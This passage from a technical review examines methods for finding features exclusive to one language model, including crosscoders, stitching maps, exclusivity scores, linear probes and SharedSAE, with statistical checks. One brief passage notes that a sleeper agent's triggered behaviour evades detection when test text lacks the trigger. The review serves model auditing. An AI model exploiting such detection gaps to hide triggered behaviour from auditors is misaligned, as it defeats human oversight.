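which is smallest at v = w ≈ 0.71. The map therefore carries legal citations onto recipes, much as the rotation did. A researcher who compares the effects of steering will notice the mistake, because A writes about court cases and B writes about food.

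### The exclusivity score

Jiralerspong and Bricken use a stitching map, trained separately from the crosscoder, to calculate an exclusivity score for each latent:

1. They carry the latent's decoder vector into the other model.
2. They steer the source model with the original vector and the other model with the carried one, using 11 strengths from 0 to 10 and three open-ended prompts, such as "Tell me something".
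3. Claude Opus 4.1 filters out latents that have no clear effect on the source model.
4. For the rest, Claude rates the similarity of the two models' outputs from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating.

A score of 5 means the effect did not transfer. For example, a latent for floating islands made Llama describe a floating island resort, but the vector carried over to Qwen made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". A latent for mathematical vectors scored 2 because it eventually made both models write about vectors. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked 25 of Claude's ratings by hand.

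They compared the DFC with a standard crosscoder, starting with 500 latents from each model's exclusive set and 500 shared latents in each dictionary. Scores for the DFC's exclusive latents were concentrated at 5. Scores for the standard crosscoder's exclusive latents had two peaks, with many more latents scoring 1. For shared latents, the two dictionaries had nearly identical score distributions.

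For the standard crosscoder, the latents treated as exclusive were the 500 most extreme for each model, though these still contributed to both reconstructions. Their relative decoder norms averaged 0.888 for Llama and 0.165 for Qwen, where 1 would mean strictly exclusive to Llama and 0 strictly exclusive to Qwen. The comparison therefore shows only that reserved latents transfer less well than latents that lean towards one model, not that the other model lacks the reserved latents' features.

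Two of the political features passed a more specific test, in which Jiralerspong and Bricken steered both models on 30 questions about the relevant country. The CCP alignment feature had almost no effect on Llama's answers. The American exceptionalism feature left Qwen's rating at 20%, the lowest the scale allows.

A score of 5 is weaker evidence that an ordinary latent is exclusive if shared features often get that score too. Suppose 200 of 1,000 reserved latents represent features that the other model lacks, and that 90% of these and 40% of the other 800 score 5. Then 500 latents score 5, but only 180 of them, or 36%, are exclusive. The 90% and 40% are invented, but researchers could estimate the rate for shared features from latents in the shared set. The top-scoring latents for hiking trails and the Django web framework suggest that this rate is well above zero.

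### Why a feature that both models have can fail to transfer

Chen and colleagues' experiments with languages give the clearest evidence that transfer can fail for a shared feature. For each of 20 European languages, they calculated one direction in Gemma-2-2B and one in Gemma-2-9B, each intended to make the model answer in that language, and then transferred each direction to the other model. All of the 2B model's directions worked at least some of the time in the 2B model itself, but five of the 9B model's directions worked on no more than 2% of prompts in the 9B model. The table gives the share of 163 prompts that each model answered in the intended language.

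| Language | 2B, own direction | 9B, own direction | 9B, direction from 2B | 2B, direction from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% | 79% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% | 48% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% | 48% |
| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% | 2% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% | 77% |

Both models have a direction that produces Greek, but the smaller model's direction almost never works in the larger one. By the logic of the exclusivity score, Greek would look exclusive to the 2B model and Czech would look exclusive to each model. For French, the 9B model's own direction worked on only 9% of prompts, while the direction carried over from the 2B model worked on 69%, so even failing to find a working direction inside a model is weak evidence that none exists.

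Transfer worked better for languages that were more common in the web text Chen and colleagues used to train the map. This is expected of a map trained on squared error, because ignoring a feature of size 1 that is active on one token in 100,000 adds only 0.00001 to the average error. Qwen's features for Hong Kong and Taiwan are probably rare in general text too, which could partly explain their top scores.

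Features for meaning may be especially vulnerable. Chen and colleagues used a rough automatic test to separate them from features for sentence structure, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list. The structural features transferred fairly consistently, while those for meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

**The whole map may be poor.** *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) fitted linear maps from several models to Llama-3.2-3B and tested how often a mapped activation could be matched to its own text among 4,096. The maps succeeded at least 90% of the time for some models and at most 5% for the rest. With one of the low-scoring maps, nearly every feature would seem exclusive to one model.

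Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B probably aren't such a pair. Kim and colleagues mapped both models into a shared space, where at least 99.9% of these searches succeeded. But a map can lose a few rare directions even if it identifies nearly every text.

The sizes of the models' activations also matter. GPT-OSS-20B's activations have 2,880 dimensions and those of DeepSeek's model have 4,096, so any linear map from DeepSeek's model to GPT-OSS must send at least 1,216 dimensions to zero. Training will tend to discard the dimensions whose loss adds least to the average error, and rare features are likely to lie in those dimensions.

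**The offset may distort the direction.** Jiralerspong and Bricken's formula for the carried vector is Wd + c, where c is the offset. If Wd is (1, 0) and c is (0, 2), the result is (1, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the correct direction, Wd. Every carried vector would also contain the same c. In three of their five published examples, strong steering made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", although the latents concerned floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language. The shared offset could cause this, but so could a general tendency in Qwen to break down this way.

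**The steering may be too weak or too strong.** In several of these examples, Qwen answered normally at strength 3 and mostly repeated itself at strength 5, so the range of strengths that could produce a recognisable effect is narrow. Matching the lengths of the vectors does not always help. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) replaced one Pythia model's activations with activations mapped from another. The share of answers containing the correct one fell from 8.8% to about 0.3%, and the result was still strongly negative after a correction for vector length.

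**The later layers may respond differently.** Kim and colleagues inserted a translated activation from Llama into the middle of Qwen, at the end of a prompt asking which AI model it was. The combined model answered that it was Qwen. In general, the next tokens from such combined models matched those of the model supplying the later layers 72 to 88% of the time. Two models could therefore represent the same feature and still produce different text when steered with it.

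**The encoding may be nonlinear.** Chen and colleagues note that researchers have found language model features that no single direction represents. A linear map could also miss a relationship that another method captures. A shared sparse dictionary predicted the other model's activations better than the best linear map did on all twelve directed pairs of models that *SharedSAE* tested.

The score can also overstate how much a feature is shared. Claude rated a latent for legal language as fully shared because both models kept returning to the word "problem", although at strength 5 Qwen wrote mostly about "the user". A successful transfer also doesn't prove that the other model has a matching feature. If B represents only the parts of a legal citation, as in an earlier example, the map could send A's legal citation direction to a weighted sum of the directions for those parts. Steering B with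 that sum might produce legal citations even though B never combines the parts itself.

### A positive control

A failed transfer is stronger evidence that a feature is absent if the same procedure succeeds for features that both models are known to have. The persona vectors for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" seem suited to this test, because Jiralerspong and Bricken steered Qwen with translated versions of them and saw recognisable effects. But they translated the vectors using the crosscoder's shared latents, not the stitching map, so their result does not validate the map used for the exclusivity score.

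Carrying the same three vectors through the stitching map would be a simple improvement. If the map failed on sycophancy, its failure on CCP alignment would be weak evidence that the feature is absent. Even if the map succeeded on sycophancy, it might fail on CCP alignment only because that feature is rare, since flattery is probably much more common in chat transcripts than discussion of Taiwan's legal status. A better control for the Taiwan feature would be a shared feature that activates about as often, perhaps one for another disputed territory.

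### Linear probes

A linear probe does not need a map. The researcher runs both models on the same text and labels each token by whether A's latent is active, then trains the probe to predict these labels from B's activations and tests it on held-out documents. Labels from people or a judge model would make the test less dependent on the dictionary that A's latent comes from.

A successful probe shows that the information is available in B in linear form. If an exclusive latent concerns a broad concept, a probe is almost certain to succeed. Kim and colleagues trained probes on four models for nine broad distinctions, including harmful versus harmless requests and toxic versus ordinary text. The average score was 0.963, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

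A probe may also succeed only because particular words indicate the concept. The researcher can check this by training another probe on B's token embeddings, before the first layer processes them. If that probe does equally well, the researcher has learned little about what B computes.

To find out whether B uses the information, the researcher has to remove it from B's activations and measure the effect. If w is the probe's weight vector, subtracting (w · x / ‖w‖²) w from each activation x sets the probe's weighted sum to zero. If B then gets worse at writing or recognising legal citations, and removing other directions of similar strength has no such effect, B probably depends on something along w. If nothing changes, B may not use the information, or it may have another copy elsewhere.

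A failed probe is stronger evidence of absence if it was trained on enough positive examples. If A's latent is active on one token in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 tokens contains only about ten positive examples, far too few to fit thousands of weights. The researcher should first confirm that a probe trained on the same number of examples can detect a shared feature that is active about as often. Even then, a failed probe rules out only linearly encoded information at the layer tested.

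Researchers can also train a probe on one model and test it on another. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) applies a frozen probe directly to the other model's representations, which requires the two models to share coordinates. Success indicates that the same linear boundary is useful in both. If the models don't share coordinates, researchers must first map one model's representations into the other's space. In *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), a classifier trained on one model's final representations kept most of its accuracy on linearly mapped representations from another.

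When a reused probe fails, retraining it can show whether the map between the models caused the failure. Chen and colleagues transferred probes from a small Pythia model to a larger one. The probes worked reasonably well on most datasets, but not on those about programming code and language. After retraining on the same transferred features, they did about as well as probes built on the larger model's own features, so the larger model already contained the information.

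### Features at another layer

All these tests examine particular layers. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the middle layers of their models, for example layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B with layer 16 of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model forms a concept at layer 16 and GPT-OSS forms it at layer 15, the feature will wrongly appear exclusive to DeepSeek's model. A larger dictionary would not help, because its input does not include activations from layer 15 of GPT-OSS.

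Layers of different models don't seem to correspond one to one. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained maps for 42 ordered pairs of models, and each map could draw on every layer of the source model. In the trained maps, each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers. For models of similar size, these maps scored 0.83 at retrieving the right activation, compared with 0.73 for maps limited to the source layer at the same relative depth.

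Chen and colleagues chose the layer in the larger model whose activations had the strongest linear relationship with those of the chosen layer in the smaller one. This is better than assuming that the models' middle layers correspond, but it finds the best match on average, and an individual feature may be clearer a few layers away. For a researcher testing one candidate feature, it is practical to train a probe at every layer of B.

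### Text that never activates the feature

Like a crosscoder, these tests can only detect features that the text activates. A sleeper agent's response to its trigger, for example, will not show up if the tests use web text that lacks the trigger. A map is limited in the same way by its training text. Chen and colleagues had less success with directions for following instructions such as formatting requests, and they suspect this is because the map's training text never included the chat template's special markers.

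Where a feature could appear but doesn't, simple statistics limit how common it can be. If it is active on a share p of tokens, the chance of seeing it on none of n independent tokens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of about

p = 3 / n.

If a detector, such as a probe, never responds in 100,000 independent tokens, the upper limit on the feature's frequency is about 3 in 100,000 tokens. This assumes that the detector catches every occurrence. If it catches only 60%, the limit rises to 5 in 100,000.

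Tokens from the same document are not independent, because a feature for legal citations may be active many times in a court ruling and never in a cookbook. If each document supplies m tokens, and ρ is the correlation between the feature's activity on two tokens of the same document, the effective number of tokens is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The table applies this to 100,000 tokens from 200 documents of 500 tokens each.

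| Correlation within a document | Effective number of tokens | Upper limit on the feature's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1,960 | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 1.5 in 100 |

Even a modest correlation makes the limit about 50 times weaker. For a given number of tokens, many short extracts from different documents are better than a few long documents.

It is usually more efficient to select texts where A's latent is active. If a detector for B finds nothing in 1,000 such passages from different documents, B's counterpart is active on at most about 0.3% of passages of this kind. But this selection excludes texts where the feature is active only in B, so the researcher also needs a general sample.

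### An order for the checks

The controls should come first, because without them a failed transfer or probe has no clear meaning.

| Check | If the result is positive | If the result is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find enough varied text that activates A's latent | Continue | The data cannot support a claim of absence |
| 2. Transfer and probe for shared features of similar density | The tests can detect a feature this rare | Improve the map or collect more text before testing the candidate |
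| 3. Carry the candidate's direction into B without the offset, and steer at many strengths | B has a direction with a similar effect, so the candidate is probably not exclusive | This map finds no direction with a similar effect |
| 4. Train a probe on B at the same layer | The information is present in linear form, and B may still lack a single matching feature | The probe finds no linear form of the information at this layer |
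| 5. Repeat the transfer and the probe at B's other layers | The models may represent the feature at different depths | The failure is not due to the choice of layer |
| 6. If any probe succeeded, remove its direction from B | If related outputs change, B probably uses the information | B may ignore the information or have another copy |
| 7. Run the detectors on a large general sample | B may use the feature in other contexts | The number of effectively independent tokens limits how common the feature can be |

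If every transfer and probe fails at every layer and the controls succeed, the researcher can conclude that B has no detectable linear counterpart to the feature on this kind of text above a stated rate. If a probe succeeds but no transfer does, the researcher can still make the narrower claim that B has the information but no single direction with the same effect.

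## How common exclusive features are

In published counts, exclusive latents make up from less than 0.1% to about 18% of a dictionary. The table lists these counts by how different the compared models are, starting with checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved during training. Ge, Shu and colleagues (*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, 2025) and Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (*Crosscoding Through Time*, 2025) trained crosscoders on checkpoints.

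| Models compared | Method | Latents in dictionary | Cut-off | Text | Exclusive latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M | Crosscoder | 98,304 | Present if the decoder vector is longer than 0.3 | Mixed web text, papers and code | No total; most features that form in training last for over 60% of checkpoints |
| Two checkpoints of Pythia-1B | L1 crosscoder | 16,384 | Over 70% of the latent's effect is in one checkpoint | The Pile | 14 of 17 latents important for a grammar task |
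| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | L1 crosscoder | 73,728 | Δ up to 0.1 or from 0.9 | Web text and chats | 4,613 (6.3%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | BatchTopK crosscoder | 73,728 | Δ up to 0.1 or from 0.9 | Web text and chats | 139 (0.19%) |
| Mixture-of-experts and dense model | BatchTopK crosscoder with designated shared latents | 23,076 classified | Δ up to 0.3 or from 0.7 | Scientific papers, code and stories | 4,136 (17.9%) |
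| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | DFC | 131,072 | 5% reserved for each model by hand | Web text and chats | 13,108 (10%) |
| Four base models from different families | SharedSAE | 32,768 | Only one model selects the latent on at least 0.1% of tokens | Educational web pages | 1,144 (3.5%), of which 24 (0.07%) passed a further test |

The percentages do not rise steadily as the models become less alike. The two rows for Gemma 2 2B cover the same models and text, but the L1 crosscoder has 33 times as many exclusive latents as the BatchTopK crosscoder. For Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, the exclusive latents Lindsey and colleagues counted make up slightly under 1% of a million latents.

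### Checkpoints of one model

Ge and colleagues used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints of two Pythia models. Some features existed in the random initial weights and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Once formed, most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is close to the maximum, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) date from step 1,000 or later. Two late checkpoints should therefore share most of their features.

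Around step 1,000, most features also rotated nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. Matching features by direction would have made it look as if training had replaced almost all of them. The crosscoder could track them through this change because it matches features by when they are active.

Ge and colleagues also tested whether a short decoder vector indicates a weak feature. For each latent in a small dictionary of 6,144, they trained a linear probe on each checkpoint's activations to predict when the latent was active. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the lengths of the decoder vectors, so probes did worse at checkpoints where the vector was short. This is some of the best evidence for using decoder norms, although these crosscoders did not use the L1 sparsity penalty that caused many false exclusives in Gemma.

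Larger dictionaries sometimes split one concept among several latents, a problem this test did not cover. In the dictionary of 98,304 latents, three latents responded to long passages of repeated text, but each existed only during its own period of training. Comparing checkpoints from two of these periods would have shown an exclusive latent in each, even though both checkpoints represented the concept. Larger dictionaries had more of these latents, but almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 used only one at a time. Ge and colleagues describe this splitting as rare and find it mostly among frequently active latents.

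Bayazit and colleagues asked which latents matter for a task. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in the verb, such as "The farmer is" and "The farmer are", and estimated how much turning off a latent weakens each checkpoint's preference for the correct verb. If the effects in two checkpoints are E₁ and E₂, the latent's score is

|E₂| / (|E₁| + |E₂|).

The score has the same form as the relative decoder norm R, but uses effects in place of lengths. One comparison covers Pythia-1B after 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training, two checkpoints with about the same accuracy on the task. The ten most important latents for each checkpoint make 17 in total, because three are on both lists. Six of the 17 score below 0.3 and eight score above 0.7, so 14 matter mainly to one checkpoint or the other.

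The other checkpoint may still represent these concepts. One of the latents specific to the earlier checkpoint responds to plural nouns. The later checkpoint presumably still recognises them, since it is just as good at choosing verbs. The result shows that a model can change which features it relies on without getting better or worse at a task. Decoder norms only partly capture such changes. When Bayazit and colleagues turned latents off one at a time in Pythia, the relative damage had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with the relative decoder norm and 0.95 with their own score.

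### A mixture-of-experts model and a dense model

Chaudhari and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model, each with five layers, on the same billion tokens, divided equally between scientific papers, program code and simple stories. Both models use the same number of weights for each token. The crosscoder, trained on the output of the third layer, explained about 87% of the variance. It had 910 latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared.

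The high total of 4,136 exclusive latents depends on generous cut-offs. A latent scores 0.7 on Δ when its shorter decoder vector is 60% as long as its longer one, so a feature can count as exclusive to one model even if it is more than half as strong in the other. The cut-off of 0.9 used for Gemma lowers that limit to 20%. The scores also did not form the three clear clusters seen in comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, so there is no natural place for a cut-off, and moving it would change the counts.

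A difference in the overall size of the two models' activations could also produce exclusive latents. If the dense model's activations were two-thirds larger and the crosscoder received them without rescaling, a feature with the same relative importance in both models would score 0.7 and count as exclusive to the dense model.

The latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model were active more often than shared ones, while those exclusive to the dense model were active less often. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer, more specialised features, but specialised features would normally be active less often. A crowded dictionary, as discussed earlier, could also explain the result: if the mixture-of-experts model's 910 exclusive latents had to cover as many exclusive features as the dense model's 3,226, each would represent several and be active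 more often. Examining what the latents mean could help decide between these explanations, but Chaudhari and colleagues did not do this.

They designated some latents as shared because an ordinary crosscoder had seemed to overestimate what the models had in common. As explained earlier, though, different coordinates could account for this. Comparing two dense models trained from different random seeds would show how many exclusive latents appear when the architecture is the same.

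### SharedSAE: one dictionary for four models

Crosscoders do not provide a usable count of exclusive features for models from different families. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that a decoder vector in an ordinary crosscoder is practically never exactly zero, so a strict definition would give almost no exclusive latents. In their DFC, they choose how many exclusive latents to reserve.

*SharedSAE* (2026) gives the most detailed analysis of apparently exclusive latents, although it aimed to replace separate SAEs with a single dictionary that works for every model. The researchers trained the dictionary on four base models with one to two billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They used a layer about 85% of the way through each model and 3.9 million aligned token positions from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages filtered for educational quality.

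In a crosscoder, each latent has one activation computed from all the models together. In SharedSAE, each model computes its own activation for every latent, so researchers can check whether a model would use a latent without help from the others. Training works as follows:

1. Each model's encoder computes activations for all 32,768 latents.
2. The method divides each model's list of activations by its length, so that no model dominates, and adds the four lists together. Without this division, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total.
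3. The 128 latents with the highest sums become the active latents for all four models. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the 128 latents alone.
4. Each model's decoder reconstructs that model's activation from its own latent activations. It also tries to do so from each of the other models' latent activations, after rescaling them. This is called cross-reconstruction.

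Let E(m, n) be the relative squared error when the latent activations come from model m and the decoder reconstructs model n. Leaving out a small term that revives inactive latents, the loss for four models is

L = ¼ Σₘ E(m, m) + ¹⁄₁₂ Σ E(m, n), where the second sum covers the 12 ordered pairs of different models.

The researchers compared SharedSAE with two earlier methods from work on vision and multimodal models. In each training step, USAE (universal sparse autoencoders) picks one model at random, and every decoder reconstructs its own model's activations from the chosen model's latent activations. SPARC, like SharedSAE, adds up the models' latent activations to select a common set of latents, but it doesn't balance the models' contributions or train any model to select latents on its own.

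| Method | Variance explained when each model selects latents alone | Median correlation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 83.1% | 0.43 after matching |
| SharedSAE | 80.3% | 0.79 |
| USAE | 76.0% | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 61.3% | 0.00 |

The correlation compares a latent's activations in two models. For USAE and SPARC, it comes from shorter training runs than the variance does.

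The models have features in common despite the zeros. With SPARC, an average of 49 of the 128 latents each model selected on a token were common to all four models, compared with 59 for SharedSAE. But Gemma used only 7,719 SPARC latents across the text, while OLMo used 31,097. On the latents Gemma used, its correlations with the other models were about 0.75. Taken at face value, the SPARC counts would mean that OLMo has more than 23,000 latents that Gemma lacks. But with SharedSAE, each of the four models used between 24,000 and 25,000 latents on the same text.

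### From 1,397 exclusive latents to 24

SharedSAE gives every decoder vector a length of 1, so the relative decoder norm cannot identify exclusive latents. It instead selects latents for each model separately and counts how many models use each latent on at least 0.1% of tokens.

| Models that use the latent | Latents, 20,000 tokens | Latents, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 9,987 | 10,776 |
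| Two or three | 1,877 | 1,650 |
| One | 1,397 | 1,144 |
| None | 19,507 | 19,198 |

With more text, the number of latents used by only one model fell from 1,397 to 1,144, but most of the individual latents changed. Only 305 of the original latents remained in this class, while 497 turned out to be shared and 593 fell below the threshold in every model. The other 839 latents in the final count were new to the class.

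Chance can easily produce such changes. Suppose the threshold is 0.1% of tokens, and all four models select a latent at that rate in the long run. In a small sample, each model has a roughly even chance of being above the threshold. If the four results were independent, the probability of exactly one model being above it would be 4 × 0.5⁴, or 25%. The real probability is lower because the models read the same text, but a dictionary with thousands of latents near the threshold would still contain many that look exclusive only by chance.

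A model can also represent a feature without selecting its latent. Each model selects its 128 strongest latents, so a feature whose latent ranks 129th counts as unused. When all four models selected latents together, the 1,144 apparently exclusive latents had a median correlation of 0.84 between models. Joint selection inflates that figure somewhat, because it makes a latent available to all the models on the same tokens. For 66 of the latents, the correlation was below 0.2 or could not be calculated.

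The researchers tested all 66. For each one, they took the 50 tokens on which its encoder responded most strongly in the model that used it, and checked how often the other models' encoders responded on the same tokens. For latents that all four models used, the most responsive of the other models' encoders typically responded on all 50. For apparently exclusive latents with high correlations, it typically responded on 76%.

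Of the 66 latents, 41 proved to be shared, and another model responded weakly to one. For the remaining 24, no other model responded on more than 4% of the tokens. These 24 make up 0.07% of the dictionary, and 21 of them belong to Gemma.

### How far to trust the figure of 24

The 24 exclusive latents are about 0.18% of the 13,578 latents that met the usage threshold in at least one model. Dividing by all 32,768 latents in the dictionary would make exclusive latents look rarer than the evidence warrants, because the test could not have found any among the 19,190 that fell below the threshold in every model.

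If latents below the threshold were exclusive at the same rate as those above it, the dictionary would have about 58 exclusive latents. If their rate were ten times higher, it would have about 360. In a separate measurement on 300,000 tokens, 925 latents had correlations near zero between models. These latents were rarer, typically active on only about 0.025% of tokens. Most were used by two or more models, but about 6%, or 55, were used mainly by one.

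The loss also strongly favours shared features. Suppose a feature accounts for one unit of relative error in each model that has it. If all four models have the feature, one latent can remove this unit from every term, and the loss falls by 1 + 1 = 2.

If only model A has the feature, the latent still has a decoder vector of length 1 in every other model. When cross-reconstruction uses A's latent activations, the latent adds an unwanted contribution to the other three reconstructions. With strength s, and a decoder vector that does nothing useful in those models, the net reduction in the loss is

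¼[1 − (1 − s)²] − ¼s² = ½(s − s²).

The best strength is s = ½, which reduces the loss by only ⅛. The shared feature reduces it by 16 times as much, whereas the ratio would be four if the loss were the average of the four models' own reconstruction errors. Exclusive features are also at a disadvantage during selection. When selection adds up activations from all four models, a feature in one model needs four times the normalised activation of a feature in all four to get the same total. When selection uses one model alone, that model is the exclusive feature's own in only an eighth of all training steps.

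The dictionary may therefore have left out many exclusive features before the researchers began counting. The training text makes this more likely, because educational web pages would rarely evoke refusals, flattery or political loyalties in base models, and these are the kinds of differences a safety review would look for. The researchers did connect a chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to the finished dictionary by training only a new encoder and decoder. The dictionary then explained as much variance as an SAE trained for that model alone. But they used the same kind of educational text, and a rare feature has little effect on the average variance explained.

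Some of the 24 could also be false exclusives. The test without selection still depends on SharedSAE's encoders, so a lack of response could mean an encoder never learned to detect the feature in its model. This problem is most likely with Gemma. Its activations have 1,152 dimensions, compared with 2,048 for the other three models, and typical activation lengths across the four models differ by a factor of about a thousand. Without Gemma's latents, only three candidates remain. A linear probe trained directly on the other models' activations would be a more independent test.

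The researchers also tested SharedSAE on synthetic data with 512 known concepts and three artificial models of 256, 192 and 128 dimensions. A single dictionary recovered the concepts as well as separately trained dictionaries that were matched freely, so a common dictionary need not lose shared concepts. But unlike Jiralerspong and Bricken's synthetic test, this test does not show how often the method finds a concept that only one model has.

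### Shared latents with different effects

SharedSAE classifies latents by when they are active. But a matching feature, as defined at the start, should also have the same effect on the model's output, and the evidence for this is weaker.

The researchers labelled 90 latents separately in each of the four models, using the texts that activated them most. For 88 of the latents, all four labels described the same concept. They also scored latents in each model on how well they detect a pattern in the input and on how much they influence the output. Across pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.52 for the input scores and 0.48 for the output scores. Even a high correlation between output scores would only show that a latent is influential in both models, not that it has the same effect in both.

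In a more direct test, the researchers added the directions for 280 latents to the models, one latent at a time, and compared the 30 tokens each model became most likely to produce. The median overlap between models was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. These scores understate the agreement because models can express the same concept in different words. For example, a latent for layers of rock promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and Chinese words with similar meanings in Qwen.

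The researchers also steered the models with 12 of the latents. Latents for broad topics worked in most of the models, with geology working in all four and religion and nutrition in three. Latents that respond to particular tokens, such as the names of months, did not make any model write about those tokens. Many latents therefore respond to the same concept in every model but affect the output somewhat differently, and a count based only on activations misses these differences.

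### Whether models converge on common representations

The low number of exclusive latents in SharedSAE fits the idea that different models learn similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that as models become more capable, their representations become more similar, even between image models and text models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) questions how far this convergence goes between different kinds of data.

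Some of the evidence for shared representations comes from models chosen because they were easy to align. Kim and colleagues built a shared space for five language models, but first excluded any candidate for which a linear map matched half or fewer of the test activations to the right text. Their results show that some models from different families are compatible, but they don't show that most are.

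Two models could converge strongly and still have exclusive features. Measures of overall similarity depend mainly on features that are common or large. If two models represented 99,000 features identically and each had 1,000 rare features of its own, such a measure could be close to its maximum. The argument for convergence is also stronger for facts about the world than for behaviour. Two models may learn similar representations of geography because both learn about the same planet, but their developers can train them to refuse different requests.

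### Why the counts cannot be averaged

The percentages in the table have different denominators. If a model has 50 exclusive features and a dictionary finds all of them, they make up 0.5% of a dictionary with 10,000 latents and 0.05% of one with 100,000. The cut-offs and the texts also differ.

Averaging would help if the errors were random and tended to cancel out, but each method has its own bias.

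| Method | What makes the count too high | What makes it too low |
|---|---|---|
| Matching separate dictionaries | Different dictionaries divide the same features differently | A loose cut-off pairs unrelated latents |
| L1 crosscoder | The penalty removes weak features or splits shared ones | Shared features crowd out exclusive ones |
| BatchTopK crosscoder | The models use the same feature in different contexts | Training and selection favour shared latents |
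| Crosscoder with designated shared latents | The models' activations differ in size, or the cut-off is loose | A designated latent absorbs part of an exclusive feature |
| DFC | Shared features fill spare reserved latents | Too few latents are reserved |
| SharedSAE | An encoder fails to detect a shared feature | The loss favours sharing, and rare latents remain unclassified |

The evidence from Gemma suggests that the L1 crosscoder's count of exclusive latents is much too high. SharedSAE's final figure of 24 probably underestimates how many exclusive features the four models have. It is less clear whether the BatchTopK crosscoder's count of 134 chat-only latents is too high or too low, since most of them passed the latent scaling tests but nobody knows how many exclusive features the crosscoder missed.

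To find out whether more distant models have more exclusive features, researchers would need to use the same method, dictionary size, cut-off and text on several pairs of models. One pair should differ only in random seed, to measure how many exclusive latents appear without any difference in design or training data.
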